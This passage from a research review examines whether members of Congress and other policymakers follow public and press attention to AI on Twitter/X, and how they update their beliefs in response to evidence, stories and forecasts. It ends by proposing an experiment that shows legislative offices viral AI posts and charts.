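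But the public may have had no influence. Suppose a company released an impressive AI model on day 1 and a lesser one on day 4. Ordinary users posted at once, while congressional offices posted a day later because an aide had to draft the post and get it approved. The table would look the same even if no legislator had seen a public post. Researchers can add news coverage to the statistical model as a third group, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, since journalists may also need a day to write. "Leads" therefore means only that one group's attention comes first and helps predict the other's.

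### Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used this method on 651,116 tweets by members of the 113th Congress. They compared these with tweets from about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 users who followed at least one of five large news outlets (the "attentive public"), and 10,000 supporters of each party. They defined a supporter as someone who followed at least three of a party's members of Congress and none of the other party's.

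Software sorted the tweets into 100 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. After dropping the non-political topics and merging duplicates, the researchers had 46 issues, from gun violence to Ebola, none of which was about AI. Their model used attention from the previous seven days and included 36 news outlets.

The table shows how much more attention the model predicts members of Congress will give an issue, in total over 15 days, after a group's attention to it rises by 10 percentage points for one day.

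| Group whose attention jumps | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 points | about 3 points |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | about 1.75 |
| Random users | 2 | 1.5 |

The influence was weaker in the other direction. When attention in Congress jumped by the same amount, for instance, Republican supporters' attention rose by only 0.75 to 1.25 points.

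Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators mainly follow their own supporters and rarely follow the general public. This conclusion depends partly on how seldom random users post about politics. A jump in their attention to an issue predicts half to two-thirds as large a rise in legislators' attention as an equal jump among supporters, but jumps of that size hardly ever happen.

News outlets also tended to take up issues before Congress did, and their coverage matched the issues party supporters discussed (a correlation of 0.79) more closely than those random users discussed (0.55). A subject that excites committed partisans can therefore reach a member both directly and through the press. The researchers caution that their method can't rule out hidden common causes.

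### Attention to AI from 2017 to 2019

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran a similar test on AI. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 5,773 New York Times articles, and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. Members posted about 1.1 million tweets over the three years studied, so only about one in 750 concerned AI.

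Schiff used keywords to identify three framings of AI: innovation and economic growth, ethical and social harms, and competition with other countries, mainly China. The percentages below are how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when output from the public or the newspaper was one standard deviation above usual, a fairly ordinary fluctuation.

| Framing | Congress's usual tweets per week | Rise with more public tweets | Rise with more Times articles |
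|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 22.4% | 13.1% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% (not significant) | 13.6% (not significant) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% (not significant) | 3.7% (not significant) |

The 22.4% rise amounts to one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. When Congress tweeted more, the public's tweets rose by only 2.4%.

These figures compare the groups within the same week, so they can't show whose attention changed first. A second analysis, which included data from the previous two weeks, also found that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The public's earlier tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

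Schiff infers that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side. The evidence that they respond differently to economic and ethical discussion is weak. The published significance levels imply a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 16 to 18 points for the innovation and ethics estimates, so chance could easily explain the 7-point gap between them. The difference between innovation and competition is larger, but Congress tweeted about competition less than once a week.

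Congress's interest in ethics also grew largely independently of the public's. The ethics framing grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets in three years, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Experts, advocates or scandals may have driven the change. People who put #AI in their tweets are also not typical citizens, and they probably resemble the attentive public in Barberá's study more than its random users.

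### Newer studies, and the change from Twitter to X

No study appears to have repeated Schiff's test with posts written since ChatGPT came out. Recent research addresses related questions, often with data that end before the AI boom or soon after it began. Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Partisanship and Representation*, classified about 5 million congressional tweets by purpose and partisanship, but their data end in 2022. *All the Tweets Fit to Print* (2026) examines whether members' tweets win them news coverage, using posts from May 2021 to July 2023. X ended free access to its data in 2023, which may partly explain why such datasets end around then.

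Tremayne (2026), in *Members of Congress and the pictures in their heads*, measured the political slant of the news outlets in members' X networks. Members with a more partisan selection of outlets voted in a more partisan way, and a small link remained after Tremayne accounted for each member's ideology. Members choose whom to follow, though, so their politics may shape their feeds more than the reverse.

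Two other studies deal directly with politicians and AI. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators to study how AI was becoming a partisan issue. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had did not share an ideology. The public statements don't show who influenced the members, and the writer calls such scoring subjective and noisy.

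In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read the 74 opinion articles about AI that they found in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. This suggests that politicians weren't leading the debate, but a count of newspaper articles can't show whether they were following it.

The old Twitter results only partly apply to X. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so Barberá's study describes how legislators responded to attention before the feed could amplify it. The separate estimates for each party are also probably out of date, because Republicans overtook Democrats in congressional activity on the platform in 2024 and widened their lead in 2025, according to Quorum's *2025 Congress on X*.

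The broader finding that members respond most to their own supporters is more likely to hold, because members still need them to win primaries. Members also still use the platform heavily. In its 2025 report, Quorum counted 618,545 posts by the current Congress, nearly as many as Barberá and colleagues collected from a two-year period, though the two counts may treat reposts differently.

### How policymakers revise their beliefs

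A legislator can tweet about AI more often without changing any belief about it. Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied beliefs directly in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, running experiments with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

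Participants first estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes, which also showed how certain they were. They then saw the results of two invented studies and estimated again. The experiment randomly varied whether one result was much better or much worse than the participant had expected, and whether the margins of error were narrow, wide or missing.

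The researchers summarised each person's reaction with a number *k*:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k \times (\text{new result} - \text{old estimate})$$

Someone who ignores the new result has a *k* of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a *k* of 1. A person who expected a gain of 4 points, sees a result of 6 and revises the estimate to 5 has a *k* of 0.5.

Good news changed people's expectations more than bad news did. It raised *k* by about 0.17 when the researchers allowed for some noise in the answers, but the effect was smaller and statistically insignificant when they kept only values between 0 and 1. People also distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, although this finding was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. In a simulation with six new studies, a person with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared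 with 4.1 for an unbiased person, and would give a 31% narrower range of likely outcomes.

Policymakers didn't have significantly stronger biases than researchers, but they started with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes. Participants took some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, which used real studies and real money, wide margins of error led them to give 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash payments.

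If policymakers treat AI results the same way, they will react too strongly to the newest point on METR's chart, where the margins of error are widest. The effect of the preference for good news is harder to predict, because a legislator who wants economic growth would welcome faster progress, while one who fears unemployment would find it alarming. In the experiment, the better result was also always the larger number, so people may have given more weight to large numbers rather than to good news.

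In the experiments, people handled uncertainty better when they saw a study's number of participants rather than an equivalent margin of error. A chart of AI progress could similarly show that an estimate is based on only 14 tasks of the relevant length. Vivalt and Coville cite other experiments in which officials judged evidence better after discussing it together, seeing many studies combined or receiving training in statistics.

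### Showing people stories, forecasts and demonstrations

The largest experiment on legislators and AI took place in late 2021, when Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Emails with stories got 30% more clicks and webinar sign-ups than the control email and worked as well as those with expert information. Stories about social harm did as well as those about economic or international competition.

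The experiment is good evidence that a single vivid case can get legislators' attention as effectively as a fact sheet, even on a technical subject. However, a click only shows that a legislator is interested, and doesn't show what they believe. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were significantly more likely to respond.

No experiment appears to have measured how AI demonstrations or forecasts change officials' estimates of progress. One opportunity came in February 2025, when research groups from 14 universities showed congressional staff tools that designed new viruses and created audio deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. Giving attendees a short questionnaire before and after the exhibition would have provided at least some evidence.

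In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups to test how they responded to forecasts about AI. They told three groups that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave the control group no forecast. ScienceBlog reports that people who read the forecasts thought automation might arrive a little sooner, but most didn't change their minds about when it would affect them or what the government should do. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* notes that the researchers didn't test whether people found the forecasts credible, so a forecast from a more trusted source might have had more effect.

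A live event seemed to have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees of a Harvard event on the subject. Among those who knew little about it beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered theirs. Confidence also rose, even among people whose estimates stayed the same. But the attendees had chosen to come and may have sensed what answer the organisers hoped for. They were also judging AI's danger rather than how fast it is advancing, so the two studies don't show that events persuade better than written forecasts.

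### Hearing from an unrepresentative few

Politicians may also misjudge what voters think about AI. In surveys of 3,765 American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found that politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. They suggested that this might be because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact politicians.

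The surveys didn't cover AI, but the same mechanism could operate on X, where the people who post about AI are unusually interested in it. Consistent with this, Barberá found that the mix of issues members discussed correlated at 0.69 to 0.77 with the mix their own supporters discussed, but at only 0.34 to 0.38 with the mix random users discussed. Some of this difference is deliberate, since politicians have good reasons to represent the people who voted for them, but it is a mistake for a member to assume that those people are typical of the whole district.

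AI can make the problem worse by imitating constituents. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a public body in Southern California received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. A state senator has since proposed a law specifying that "member of the public" doesn't include AI systems.

### A study of policymakers' sense of speed

None of this research measures how fast policymakers think AI is advancing before and after they see viral content. Researchers can collect such estimates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 about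 AI's future impact. So much happened between those surveys, including the release of ChatGPT, that nobody could attribute a change in the answers to one post.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a post. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, has already shown that such designs can work inside a real legislature, by randomly choosing which state legislators received research on pending proposals. A study of AI could assign legislative offices to four groups:

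| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Control | A popular post unrelated to AI |
| Video | A striking AI-generated clip |
| Chart | METR's time-horizon chart as people usually share it |
| Chart with context | The same chart with its success rate, kind of task and margin of error |

Before and after seeing the posts, each participant would estimate the best AI agent's 50% time horizon and what the record will be in a year. Similar questions would cover hacking and video generation. Participants would give a range as well as a best guess, to show whether a post made them more certain without making them more accurate. They would also say which AI problems Congress should deal with first. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that fades overnight matters little for legislation. Some offices would skip the first questionnaire, in case answering it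 changed how people looked at the posts.

The study would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, if people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.3^2}\,(1-0.7^2) \approx 89$$

participants, or 356 in total with one from each office. That is two-thirds of the offices in Congress, which is unrealistic, since Vivalt and Coville persuaded only 31% of eligible people to take part at workshops and 10% by email. Among the 7,300 state legislators, a response rate of 5% would be enough.

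An experiment in which researchers show aides a post would miss the effect of seeing colleagues and reporters discuss it, which may account for much of a viral post's influence. Asking a panel of aides the same few questions every month would capture some of that effect. When the next post spread, the researchers would already have answers from before it appeared, and could compare aides who saw it early with those who had not yet seen it. That comparison would be less reliable than the experiment, because aides who see AI posts early probably follow the subject more closely.

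The results could help distinguish between explanations that can't be told apart from the public record. If the video raised aides' estimates of AI's ability to hack as well as its ability to generate video, they would be inferring one capability from another. If it changed only their priorities, viral clips would be affecting what legislators work on but not how fast they think AI is advancing.
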